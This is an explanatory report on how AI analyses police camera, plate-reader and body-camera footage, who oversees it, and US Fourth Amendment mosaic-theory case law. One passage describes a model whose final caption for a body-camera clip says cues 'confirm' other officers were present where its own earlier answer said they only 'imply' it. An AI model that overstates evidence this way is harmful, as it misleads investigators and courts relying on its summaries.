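# Oversight of AI used by police and state security agencies

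## The cameras, the agencies and the bodies that check them

Police forces and state security agencies film streets, vehicles and people, and now use software to search the footage. AI analysis means using software to recognise, label, link or summarise what cameras and microphones recorded. Judges, legislators, auditors and others oversee it by deciding whether an agency may use such software, monitoring how the agency uses it, and stepping in when it causes harm.

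Paterson, a city in northern New Jersey, is a recent example of one police force using many of these tools. News 12 New Jersey (2026) reported that the department opened a Real Time Operations Center at its headquarters in January 2026, where staff monitor video and data. According to Johnson's *Drones, live video feeds and LPRs*, the centre combines the city's own cameras, plate readers (cameras that photograph passing vehicles and record plate, place and time), gunshot sensors, and software that analyses video from officers' body cameras. Residents and businesses can also share footage from their security cameras through a platform named Fusus. The force has flown drones for five years. At first only its Emergency Response Team could use them, but now several units can, for searches, investigations and large incidents. Paterson police say the investment is already producing results, and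 cite a fall of more than 40% in shootings over the year. The centre had only just opened when they gave that year-end figure, so it cannot have contributed much to the fall.

Other New Jersey forces use different AI tools. According to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026), a growing network of AI cameras tracks pedestrians and motorists in Trenton, the state capital, and officers in Mount Holly and Eastampton use AI to draft incident reports. Police in Cape May County used AI to look for clues in the decades-old disappearance of an 11-year-old boy.

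### Three sources of footage

Fixed cameras on poles and buildings record whatever passes. Cities own some of them, and shops and householders own many more. Until recently, someone had to watch the recordings to find anything in them, but software can now do much of this.

A plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, and software turns the photograph into a short record. Cameras from Flock Safety, the best-known vendor, record the plate number, make, model, colour, location, date and time for every vehicle in view, whether or not the driver has broken a rule (Queally, 2026). Some plate readers are fixed and others are mounted on patrol cars. Police can load a list of wanted vehicles and wait for an alert, as Camden County's crime centre does. A lieutenant there told Pradelli and Mettendorf (2026), in *Living with A.I*, that the screen "only shows us the needle" and leaves out the haystack.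 Police can also search past records to see where a car has been.

How far back police can search plate-reader records depends on how long agencies keep them. The retention period is three years in New Jersey, against 30 days in most states, and 523 of the state's roughly 530 law enforcement agencies use plate readers. *The Cameras See Everything. Town Hall Sees Nothing* (Margaryan, 2026) summarises these figures from an investigation by the news site NJ.com. Satenik Margaryan, a professor of criminal justice and a critic of the technology, asked the mayor of Bloomfield, New Jersey, about plate readers at a local Home Depot store at a public meeting in October 2026. The mayor answered that the town had no power to tell a private business which cameras it could have. A council that controls what its own police buy may therefore control only some of the cameras that film its streets.

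Uniformed officers in Paterson wear a body camera on the chest at all times on duty. According to the Paterson Police Department's *Body Worn Cameras* page, the cameras are partly for gathering evidence but above all for documenting how officers treat the public. AI analysis can move beyond the original purpose of body cameras by using the same recordings to examine the people officers meet. The R Street Institute, a think tank, opens its report *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* with a patrol officer walking up to a small gathering while a drone watches from above and a coffee shop's security camera zooms in on the crowd. All three video streams go to a distant crime centre that uses facial recognition. The institute favours this future, with safeguards such as limits on facial recognition at protests.

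Much of the current concern is about police combining data streams. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) reported that experts find other police tools more troubling than Flock's cameras, and described crime-centre software as a way for police to aggregate immense amounts of data.

### Police and state security agencies

Some police work becomes public in the normal course of a case, because an arrest can lead to a charge and then a trial, where a defence lawyer may ask how officers found the suspect. A local force also answers to someone whom voters can reach, usually a mayor or council. In Paterson, however, the state attorney general has controlled the police since 2023, after years of complaints about corruption and excessive force.

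State security agencies work largely in secret on intelligence, border control or internal security. Their surveillance may lead to a deportation or to a file that no outsider reads, so often there is no trial at which anyone could question the method. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a US federal agency, is one of them. Vital City's *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York* lists ICE's "unencumbered embrace" of phone geofencing and phone-hacking spyware among the reasons Americans are uneasy about AI in law enforcement.

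Police and state security agencies often use the same equipment and data. New Jersey's Office of Homeland Security and Preparedness runs its own plate reader programme, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *New Jersey Office of Homeland Security and Preparedness*. NJ.com reports that police in the township of Edison share their plate data with 88 other agencies, including federal ones. A camera that a town bought to find stolen cars can therefore serve an agency the town has no say over.

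### The legal terms

In the United States the law starts from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the state. Under the amendment, a warrant (a judge's written permission to search or seize) must rest on probable cause and a sworn statement, and must describe the particular place and the particular persons or things. The founders had general warrants in mind, which let officers search more or less whom they liked. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) quotes defence lawyers in a 2026 Supreme Court case as saying that general warrants let the government "search first and develop suspicions later". Critics see the same danger in a database that records every driver before anyone is a suspect.

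An officer who wants to search a garage for stolen goods gives a neutral judge or magistrate a sworn written statement of what she knows. If the facts amount to probable cause, meaning a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found there, the judge signs a warrant for that garage and those goods. Probable cause requires more than a hunch but less than the proof needed at trial. The amendment does not define the standard, as EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, points out, and courts have worked it out case by case. They have also allowed some searches without a warrant, for instance in an emergency or with the owner's consent.

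All of this applies only if the police conduct is a "search" in the legal sense. For much of the twentieth century, courts asked whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. In Katz v. United States (1967), FBI agents had fixed a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth and recorded a man placing bets. The Supreme Court held that this was a search even though the agents never entered the booth, because a caller who shuts the door is entitled to assume that nobody is listening in. Under the test that courts took from Justice John Harlan's concurring opinion, the state conducts a search when it intrudes on a *reasonable expectation of privacy*, one that the person actually holds and that society accepts as reasonable.

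The Katz decision gave no protection to what a person knowingly exposes to the public. An officer who notes down a passing car is therefore not conducting a search, and the same reasoning long covered street cameras. It may no longer apply when software combines thousands of such observations. Under the mosaic theory, many observations that are each lawful alone can together amount to a search.

The third-party doctrine also put many records beyond the Fourth Amendment's reach. Under *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to others, such as the numbers they dial through a telephone company. Mobile phones have put the doctrine under strain, because a phone sends companies its owner's location all day. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) traces the change through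 two cases. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of location records from a phone network. The second case, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), concerned only a few hours of records. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, police used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google's records led them to Okello Chatrie.

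The government argued that Chatrie had voluntarily let Google collect the data, but the Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy. Police now generally need a warrant for such data (Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). There is a separate dispute over how far this reasoning applies to plate readers, whose records are often stored on a private company's servers.

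When police do break the rule, the main remedy in a criminal case is the exclusionary rule, which bars the prosecution from using at trial what officers found through an unlawful search. Courts created it to deter police, and they have narrowed it on the ground that exclusion cannot deter an officer who believed she was acting lawfully. In *United States v. Alberto Leon* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court introduced this good-faith exception for officers who reasonably relied on a warrant later found to lack probable cause.

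The Court has since widened the exception, which had mostly covered mistakes by judges and other officials, to include some errors in police records. In Herring v. United States (2009), it excused such an error after officers arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn months earlier but still listed in its records. The Congressional Research Service's *Herring v. United States* places the case in a line of rulings that have narrowed the exclusionary rule since the late 1970s. Justia's *Narrowing Application of the Exclusionary Rule* quotes the resulting standard, which reserves exclusion for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or "in some circumstances recurring or systemic negligence". A single false entry will therefore rarely keep evidence out, but a force that keeps using a database it knows is full of errors runs a greater risk of having evidence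 excluded.

Davis v. United States (2011) extended the good-faith exception to officers who follow a precedent that a higher court later overturns. Davis argued that judges should exclude evidence in such cases partly to help Fourth Amendment law develop. The Court rejected this, and the Congressional Research Service's *Davis v. United States* describes a growing impression that police culpability is now the only factor that counts. The first defendant to challenge a new technology may persuade the court that its use was an unlawful search and still see the evidence admitted, which gives defendants less reason to bring the challenge.

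### Who can check an agency, and when

*Courts* issue warrants, rule on evidence and hear lawsuits, but they wait for someone to bring them a case.

*Legislatures*, from Congress down to city councils, do not have to wait. More than a dozen states have passed laws on facial recognition, drones or plate readers, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in Kiowa County Press' *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. *License Plate Tracking and Police AI* (Migueis, 2026) compares two plate reader bills that were before New Jersey lawmakers in October 2026. One would require data to be deleted after two days and would require public audits. The other would require deletion after 90 days and set rules on warrants and sharing.

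*Auditors and inspectors* examine an agency's records, and the value of their work depends on how independent they are of the agency. The State of New Jersey's *2023 Audit of Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) Data* (2024) was the first of its kind in the state, and 517 agencies certified that they had completed it. Each agency reviewed a sample of its own searches, and those with fewer than 100 searches had to check only five. WRNJ Radio reported that when the 2024 edition came out, Attorney General Matthew Platkin presented it as proof that the state used the technology responsibly. His office also controlled the Paterson police, who use plate readers.

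*Defendants* have the strongest motive to find out what an agency did, and a court must listen to them. But they can act only if prosecutors charge them and they learn that an AI tool played a part. People who aren't charged can sue instead, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) did over the Baltimore police's aerial surveillance.

The *press*, with researchers and residents, cannot compel anyone to do anything. It can publish what officials have not looked for, as NJ.com did.

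The tools that these bodies hold act at different moments:

| When | Tool | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Vote on acquiring or using a system, which an approval ordinance makes compulsory | City or county council |
| Before use | Law on permitted purposes, sharing and retention | Legislature |
| Before use | Accuracy test | The agency or an outside tester |
| Before each search | Warrant | Judge, at an officer's request |
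| During use | Review of the audit log, the record of who searched, when and why | Supervisor, auditor or inspector |
| After harm | Motion to exclude evidence | Defendant, before a judge |
| After harm | Lawsuit, sometimes followed by a court-appointed monitor | Anyone whom the agency has injured |

Control before use can prevent harm, but only if an agency has to ask for permission. Camden County's police have nine drones, and New Jersey 101.5's *Camden County police have deployed the region's largest drone fleet* reports that two private donors gave $430,000 towards the fleet. Police don't have to request public money for equipment bought with gifts, which removes one of the usual occasions for questions. An ACLU lawyer complained that the public did not know the department's drone policy, or whether anyone would audit the pilots.

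Review during use requires honest records and someone to read them. Remedies after harm require people to know they have been harmed, and NJ.com found that New Jersey residents cannot learn whether police have searched for their license plate. These remedies can also take a long time. In September 2026 a judge released the Oakland, California, police from federal monitoring that followed a civil rights case unconnected with AI. According to *Federal Judge Ends 23 Years of Oversight of Oakland Police Department* (2026), officials described the monitoring as the longest of its kind for any police department in US history.

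## How AI turns footage into a searchable record of people

A judge or auditor who checks one of these systems needs to know what it stores about people and what officers can search for. Plate readers, face matching and video search process images in much the same way. Detection software finds the relevant part of a camera image, such as a licence plate or a face, and other software converts it into text or a list of numbers that a computer can compare quickly. The system stores the result in an index that links each entry to its image, so an officer can type a query and find the right picture without playing the footage. The system can also check each new entry against a saved query and send an alert when one matches.

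The system turns footage of everyone who passes the camera into searchable records before an officer needs a reason to search.

### Plate readers

Licence plates are the simplest case because they are already text. Flock's cameras send photographs over a mobile network to cloud servers, according to Flock Safety (2025). Software there records the plate, make, colour and features such as decals and bumper stickers, so police can search for a car when they know only part of the plate, or none of it. A bumper sticker can also reveal the driver's politics or religion.

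The main list of wanted vehicles, or hot list, comes from the FBI's National Crime Information Center. Flock's copy refreshes at least every 24 hours, so a car that its owner recovered in the morning may still set off an alert that afternoon. Officers receive alerts by text message, email or app, and according to Flock, it is up to them to confirm the entry with a dispatcher.

Customers can add their own lists. A brochure from Flock Safety shows a sample alert for a suspended student driving onto a campus. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, points to an announcement that private companies could add vehicles to shared hot lists, so a company could put a driver on a list that police receive based on its own suspicion.

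### Face matching

Face recognition software first finds the face in the frame and adjusts it to a standard size and angle. A neural network then converts the face into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Engineers train the network on a large number of people, with many photographs of each, until it produces similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

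To compare two faces, the software calculates a similarity score from their embeddings *a* and *b*. A common formula is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of the list as a geometric arrow. A score of 1 means that the arrows point the same way. Take a toy embedding of three numbers, (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its similarity to (0.8, 0.6, 0) is 0.96, and its similarity to (0, 0.6, 0.8) is 0.48. With a threshold of 0.7, the software would report the first pair as a match and ignore the second. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would make both pairs matches.

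Live facial recognition compares each passer-by with everyone on a watchlist and sends an alert when a similarity score passes a set threshold. If 10,000 people walk past and the list holds 1,000 faces, the software makes ten million comparisons, so even a tiny error rate can produce false alerts. Retrospective facial recognition takes one face from stored footage and ranks a database of photographs by their similarity to it. If an agency sets the software to return the top twenty candidates whatever their scores, it will return twenty even when the right person is not in the database. The score measures how alike two faces look, not the probability that they belong to the same person.

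The agency also has to decide whether to keep the embeddings of faces that match nobody. If it does, it has a searchable record of everyone who walked by.

### Asking questions in plain language

Until recently, engineers had to train software separately for each kind of object they wanted it to find. A vision-language model, which learns from pictures and text together, can answer a question about an image, asked in ordinary words. On its *Flock FreeForm* page, Flock Safety invites police to search their video for descriptions such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reported that a related Flock tool finds a few dozen relevant images in seconds.

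Some systems search video by asking an AI model questions about individual frames. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) took one frame per second from crime videos and asked questions such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" A model answered yes or no and gave a confidence score. Frames with a yes and a high enough score went to a human reviewer, and a log recorded the time, question, answer and score. The researchers set the cut-off at the tenth-highest score among each model's yes answers. This fixed the length of the reviewer's list, so a weak candidate could reach it if the others were weaker.

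The wording of the question also affected the results. When the researchers asked whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the crime, one model returned "uncertain" for about 80% of the frames in a validation sample. To repeat a search, an auditor therefore needs the exact question as well as the topic.

Software can also summarise footage, and a summary can overstate the evidence. *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), a paper co-written by staff of the body camera maker Axon, gives an example from a 60-second clip in which an officer chases and tackles a man. A model summarised the clip, then software wrote follow-up questions, ran the model on the clip again to answer them, and combined everything into a final caption. One follow-up answer stated that sounds and brief glimpses "imply" that other officers were there, but the final caption stated that the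 same cues "confirm" it.

### OmniEye, step by step

*OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that university researchers built with the police in Rochester, New York, to search and review body camera footage. The system uses Gemma 4, a model whose weights anyone can download, and runs entirely on the department's computers because privacy and evidence rules restrict sending such footage to an outside company.

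OmniEye cuts each recording into 30-second windows. Each window overlaps the previous one by five seconds, so that an event on the boundary keeps some context. The software gives the model one frame per second together with the sound, so it can flag conflicts between the two, such as shouting over a calm picture.

The model fills in a fixed form for every window. The form holds descriptions of the picture and sound, a transcript labelled by speaker, the number of people, and whether the window shows physical contact or a drawn weapon. It also includes a score from 0 to 1 for how unusual the window is and a label of "Boring", "Could be interesting" or "Must absolutely watch". The database can filter on these fields and rank the descriptions by how well their words match a query, giving rare words more weight.

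A reviewer types a question, and a software agent, a program in which a language model chooses the next step, turns it into a database search. In the researchers' worked example, the reviewer asks whether any officer drew a firearm during a shift:

1. The agent selects windows marked as showing a drawn weapon and ranks them by words such as "gun" and "holster". This yields nine candidates.
2. It runs the model again on the video and sound of the top six, the most it may recheck for one question. This time it asks specifically whether someone draws a firearm, and who. Four answers are yes, one is no and one is unsure.
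3. It drafts an answer that cites five windows. The model never rechecked one of them, so a filter deletes that citation and the sentence that depends on it.
4. The reviewer receives an answer with four citations, each of which opens the 30 seconds of footage behind it.

The second pass is necessary because the model filled in its forms before anyone had asked about firearms, and a general description may omit details that a later question needs. The rule also prevents the agent from citing a clip it found only through the index. But the same model makes both passes and can repeat its own mistake, and three of the nine candidates remain unchecked. The answer can support a claim that officers drew guns in those four clips, but not that they drew them nowhere else.

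The researchers tested OmniEye on a sample of 1,000 recordings from an archive of more than 90,000. Two trained annotators judged 500 windows of the footage without seeing the software's labels. One marked 278 as worth reviewing and the other only 59, of which 56 were also on the first annotator's list. They largely agreed on which windows mattered more but disagreed on how many were worth reviewing. OmniEye ranked footage reasonably well. The first annotator gave high priority to 60% of the 25 windows OmniEye scored as most unusual, compared with 18% of the whole sample. The department does not yet use the system daily and is starting with its archived recordings.

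### Joining footage to other records

Footage rarely contains a name, but data fusion, which joins footage with records held elsewhere, can supply one. It links databases through details they share. A plate number leads to a vehicle registration, which gives the owner's name and address, and the name leads to arrest reports, jail records or a phone number. Each link can point to the wrong person, because owners lend their cars and different people share names.

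Flock is building Nova, a product that combines data from different sources. 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* reports that, in leaked audio, the company said it wanted police to "jump from LPR [license plate reader] to person" using people-lookup tools, commercial data brokers and data from breaches. The audio is evidence of a plan and does not establish what the finished product includes. Flock Safety's *One Platform, One Picture, One Clear Mission* describes a tool in which an officer types a name, phone number or plate and sees police files, dispatch records, plate reads, jail data and public records together.

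Fusing databases is hard to oversee because each may have its own lawful purpose and approval, while the power to combine them comes later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that San Diego police signed up for a Nova pilot without announcing it. The department said it had not activated Nova and that the pilot would have left out plate reader data. It also said it would not have to tell the public if it started using the software.

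### What it costs to watch

OmniEye's test can be used to estimate how much labour AI analysis replaces. The software cut the sample's 993 usable recordings into 17,096 windows, with a new window starting every 25 seconds. The footage therefore lasts roughly 117 hours, an average of about seven minutes per recording. At that average, the full archive of 90,000 recordings would last about 10,600 hours.

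Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage* that reviewers often have to watch such footage in real time. At that speed, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need more than five years to get through the archive. Stanley gives a price of roughly 10 cents per hour of video for analysis by a commercial cloud model. The table assumes that a human reviewer costs $30 an hour.

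| Way of reviewing the archive | Human hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| People watch everything | 10,600 | $318,000 |
| AI processes everything and nobody watches | 0 | $1,060 |
| AI processes everything and people watch the "Must absolutely watch" clips | 450 | $14,600 |

The last row assumes that people review only the 3.5% of windows that OmniEye put in its top category. This takes little work, but in the test it would have been a poor way to review footage, because the top category held only 13 of the 90 windows that the first annotator rated high priority. AI can help people find an example of something quickly, but a thorough review still takes many hours of human work.

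Rochester cannot use the cloud service because the footage has to stay on the agency's own systems. The model that ranked best in the VESSI tests took about 23 minutes to process 156 minutes of video. At that speed, one machine would finish the Rochester archive in about 65 days. OmniEye writes a much longer record than a yes-or-no answer, and on a small graphics card it could take up to two and a half minutes to process every 25 seconds of new footage. An agency with little equipment would have to wait longer or process less footage.

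Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* puts the cost of using AI to process footage from all 100 million security cameras in America at about $30 billion a year. The estimate assumes one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data) per frame, and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. It leaves out the cost of transmitting and storing the video and of getting access from the cameras' many owners. Having people watch the footage around the clock, one per screen, would take some 440 million full-time workers, more than the population of the United States.

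### Who gains power over whom

Low-cost AI analysis gives agencies more power over the public, first of all because it lets them search the past. Officers once had to decide in advance whom to follow. With an index, they can choose a person today and look up where that person was last month, or as far back as the records go. Old material that nobody had time to read also becomes useful. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, podcast host Patrick McKenzie discusses the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, which receives about four million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none of them. ICE agents already run about a million queries a year on the database of these reports.

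The index also covers people whom nobody suspects. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that police have used Flock's cameras at least hundreds of times to look for people rather than cars. One search was for a "person on skateboard", and some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Such searches return everyone who fits the description. Other Flock functions start without a suspect, such as a "Convoy Search" for vehicles that often appear together and an alert for suspect vehicles seen in several states. Stanley (2025) objects that the company has moved from investigating suspicion to generating it. Cars that travel together may belong to thieves, but they may also belong to families or people driving to the same church, and the software has no record of why they are together.

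Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) predicts systems that detect every act of littering or jaywalking, attach it to an official record and fine the person immediately. The costs above suggest that expense would not prevent this.

Agencies also depend on fewer people to search footage. A police chief who wanted to find a political critic in 90,000 recordings would once have needed several employees to spend a year or more looking, and any of them could have refused or called a journalist. Once the index exists, one person can do it. Dwarkesh Podcast's essay makes a similar point about force, citing the East German border guards who in 1989 refused to shoot people trying to leave. Such refusals matter most when a government uses surveillance to stay in power.

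*Managers gain power over officers* from the same tools. Every OmniEye record has a field for the officer's identity, and reviewers can filter by it. The researchers had the system answer an eight-question form that Rochester's supervisors use, for two recordings, and it gave a citation for all sixteen answers. The department plans to use OmniEye to find gaps in training. A supervisor who used to sample a few videos could go through an officer's whole archive, whether to correct bad habits or to find a pretext against someone who had complained. The researchers offer the source code only to verified law enforcement and public safety agencies, so people outside those agencies do not get the same access.

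Vendors gain power over agencies when they run the system. Thousands of agencies in 49 states can search Flock's data, and in August 2026 the company announced changes to its platform after officers had abused it, according to Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about not giving your* (2026). One company's decision can therefore expand or restrict what police across the country can do. The ACLU describes how Flock planned to let police request live video and 15-second clips from cameras that had taken only still pictures, so a council that approved a plate reader may end up with a video camera.

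A vendor can also refuse some uses of its models. The AI company Anthropic would not drop its ban on using its models for mass surveillance, and the US Department of War declared it a supply chain risk in response, a label that could cut it off from military contractors. An agency that runs a downloadable model on its own computers, as Rochester does, does not depend on a vendor's consent, but it also loses a possible check on how it uses the model.

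## The mosaic theory: when many lawful observations become a search

The mosaic theory is the main argument that police generally need a warrant to combine sightings, such as a plate reader's records, even when each sighting is lawful on its own. American judges developed it in cases about a radio beeper, a GPS tracker, phone records and surveillance planes, but have never settled on a single version.

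### From one journey to a month of journeys

Minnesota narcotics officers suspected a man of buying chemicals to make drugs. With the seller's consent, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a container of chloroform that he bought. They followed the chloroform by car and by radio towards Wisconsin, but lost both the car and the signal when the driver tried to shake them off. About an hour later, a receiver in a helicopter picked up the signal at a cabin occupied by a man named Knotts. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that no search had taken place. A driver on public roads shows everyone where he is going, and a police car following at a distance could have seen what the beeper revealed. Knotts objected that police could then watch any citizen around the clock without a judge knowing. Justice William Rehnquist replied that if such "dragnet-type law enforcement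 practices" came about, there would be time enough to decide whether other principles applied.

In 2005 agents were investigating Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner suspected of dealing cocaine. They had a warrant to attach a GPS tracker to his wife's Jeep in the District of Columbia within ten days. They attached it on the eleventh day, in Maryland, so prosecutors had to argue that the agents needed no warrant. The tracker recorded the Jeep's location to within 50 to 100 feet for 28 days and sent back more than 2,000 pages of data. A jury convicted Jones, and the judge sentenced him to life in prison.

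In *USA v. Maynard* (2010), named after a co-defendant, the federal appeals court in Washington reversed Jones's conviction. The *Knotts* officers had followed one trip, whereas these agents tracked Jones "24 hours a day for 28 days". *Privacy Expectations in the Use of GPS Tracking Devices* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2010) puts this contrast at the centre of the ruling. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that Jones had not exposed the whole month's movements to the public, because the chance of any stranger seeing all of them was practically nil. He added that the movements together revealed more than each did alone. One visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit followed some weeks later by a trip to a baby shop reveals a good deal. Ginsburg took the word "mosaic" from the government's own lawyers, who had long used the idea to justify withholding documents that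 looked harmless one by one.

On the day of the ruling, *D.C. Circuit Introduces “Mosaic Theory” Of Fourth Amendment*, a post on the legal blog the Volokh Conspiracy, called it potentially revolutionary. The full court declined by five votes to four to rehear the case. Chief Judge David Sentelle, dissenting from that refusal (D.C. Circuit, 2010), argued that if the expectation of privacy in each trip is zero, adding up any number of trips still gives zero. The three judges who had decided the case replied that they had ruled only on the GPS tracker, not on prolonged visual surveillance.

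In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the agents had conducted a search, but for different reasons. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of them, relied on an old property rule because the agents had physically intruded on the Jeep. That reasoning does not cover a street camera, which involves no physical intrusion.

Justice Samuel Alito and three colleagues would have decided the case on the length of the tracking rather than the trespass. They accepted short-term monitoring on public streets. Over a longer period, Alito wrote, society had expected that police "simply could not" record every movement of a car, because doing so would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft. He did not say when tracking becomes a search, only that it had done so in this case before the four weeks were up. He also left open the possibility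 of longer tracking in cases of "extraordinary offenses".

Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion and also agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, giving that view five votes. She went further than Alito and would have asked whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements so that it can learn their beliefs and habits "more or less at will". She also worried that cheap, secret tracking escapes the limits that small budgets and public hostility usually place on the police.

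### Phone records and surveillance planes

Police in Detroit arrested four men over a series of robberies of electronics and phone shops, and one of them gave the FBI the phone numbers of accomplices. Prosecutors then obtained phone company records on Timothy Carpenter under a federal statute that required less than probable cause. The records contained 12,898 location points over 127 days, about 101 a day, each placing his phone in an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), five Supreme Court justices held that obtaining the records was a search. The order to one of the two phone companies covered only seven days of records, and the Court held that obtaining that much is a search but did not decide whether obtaining less is.

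In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". He relied on how long the tracking lasted, how revealing the location records were, and how cheaply police could get them. He also relied on the fact that companies log everyone, so police can retrace the past movements of a person who was not a suspect at the time. He never used the word "mosaic", and he said the ruling did not call into question conventional tools "such as security cameras".

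A Baltimore police program tested the limits of this reasoning. From May to October 2020, a contractor flew planes that photographed about 32 square miles every second, covering about 90% of the city for about twelve hours a day, weather permitting. Each person appeared as a single pixel. When police asked about a shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, analysts tracked the dots to and from the scene and could add images from street cameras and license plate readers along their routes. The contract provided for 45 days of storage.

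Community activists sued, and in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) the Fourth Circuit held, by eight votes to seven, that accessing the data from the city's planes was a search. The city argued that the planes could not follow anyone overnight. Chief Judge Roger Gregory answered that the records in *Jones* and *Carpenter* had gaps too, and that most people leave home in the morning and return in the evening, so police could find the same person again the next day. He cited a study of 15 months of phone data from about 1.5 million people, in which four random location points were enough to single out 95% of them. An audit found that the programme had kept all its images indefinitely during its first three months, although the city had told the court otherwise. Gregory mentioned the audit but did not rely on it because it was not in the record.

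### The argument, premise by premise

The opinions differ in detail, but the argument they share can be set out as follows:

1. The government conducts a search when it learns something about a person that the person reasonably expects to keep private.
2. Anyone on the street may see a single trip, so nobody can reasonably expect one trip to stay private.
3. A record of all of a person's trips over a long period reveals facts, such as an illness, a faith or an affair, that no single trip reveals.
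4. No stranger sees all of those trips, and police could rarely afford to record them, so people reasonably expect that nobody has the whole record.
5. The government therefore conducts a search when it obtains the whole record, even if each observation in it is lawful.

Sentelle uses his arithmetic to attack premise 3. It works only if a record reveals no more than the sum of what its entries reveal, which is often untrue. One photograph of a car outside a house at midnight shows where the car was that night, but photographs from 28 nights in a row show where the driver sleeps. The added information comes from the relations between entries, which multiply quickly. With 28 sightings, there are 378 pairs to compare.

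Premise 4 is weaker, because it mixes a fact about police budgets with a judgement about what people are entitled to. If tracking becomes cheap and everyone knows it, people may stop expecting the whole record to be private, and on a literal reading the protection then disappears just when the threat grows. Alito saw this difficulty in *Jones*. The usual answer is that courts should preserve the degree of privacy people had before the technology arrived, an aim both Alito and Scalia accepted. A judge who does this has to decide which past level of police capacity to use as the baseline.

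Some scholars doubt that the theory explains the *Jones* opinions. In *Much Ado About Mosaics*, Smith (2013) argued that supporters and critics of the concurrences had both exaggerated aggregation's role in them, and so read the justices' view of privacy too narrowly. Sotomayor's concern about unchecked power, for example, would apply even to an officer who tracks a personal enemy for only one afternoon.

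### Kerr's objections

The law professor Orin Kerr criticized the theory in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). He argued that courts had always asked whether each step of an investigation was a search. Under the mosaic theory, they would have to judge a whole sequence of steps together, which Kerr thought they could not do in any workable way.

His first difficulty was where to draw the line. *Maynard* and the two *Jones* concurrences offered three tests: what a stranger might see, what people expect police to do, and what the government could learn about someone's life. An officer planning surveillance would have to know which test applied and how many days it allowed. Scalia had raised the same problem in the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *United States v. Jones*, asking why four weeks was plainly too long and why a large drug conspiracy was not an extraordinary offence.

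The mosaic theory also left open which observations to add together. Suppose that city police follow a man by car for two days, state police look up his plate records for a week, and federal agents obtain three days of phone data. A court could count this as one twelve-day investigation or three short ones. It would also have to decide whether to start the count again after a month's pause, and whether to count all four weeks of a tracker's data if an officer looks at it only twice.

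Differences between technologies make it harder to decide how long surveillance can last before it becomes a search. GPS follows a car, phone records track a person less precisely, and a fixed camera records only what passes it. Courts would need either a separate time limit for each technology or a single limit with some way of converting an hour of camera footage into an hour of GPS data. Kerr doubted that judges could keep such rules up to date, since the devices change faster than cases reach a higher court.

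The mosaic theory also makes it hard to choose a remedy. If tracking becomes a search on the tenth day, a judge might exclude all the evidence or only what police gathered from that day on. Excluding everything makes nine days of lawful work unlawful in retrospect, while excluding only the later evidence lets police keep most of what they learned. Warrants are a problem too, because an officer may not know at the outset that she will collect enough to amount to a search.

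Kerr thought that judges could provide the same protection against GPS trackers through the step-by-step method, by treating any use of a particularly intrusive tool as a search from the first minute. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar approach to phone location records in *Chatrie*, when it refused to set a minimum period.

### What defenders reply

One answer to Kerr is that the law often draws arbitrary lines, and legislatures can draw this one. Christopher Slobogin's *Making the Most of United States v. Jones in a Surveillance Society* (2012) proposes a statute requiring police to have a warrant based on probable cause to track a person in public for more than 48 hours in total, and reasonable suspicion, a weaker standard, for anything between 20 minutes and 48 hours. Counting the total time settles part of the grouping problem, because police could not avoid the limit by taking breaks.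 The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but officers can follow them.

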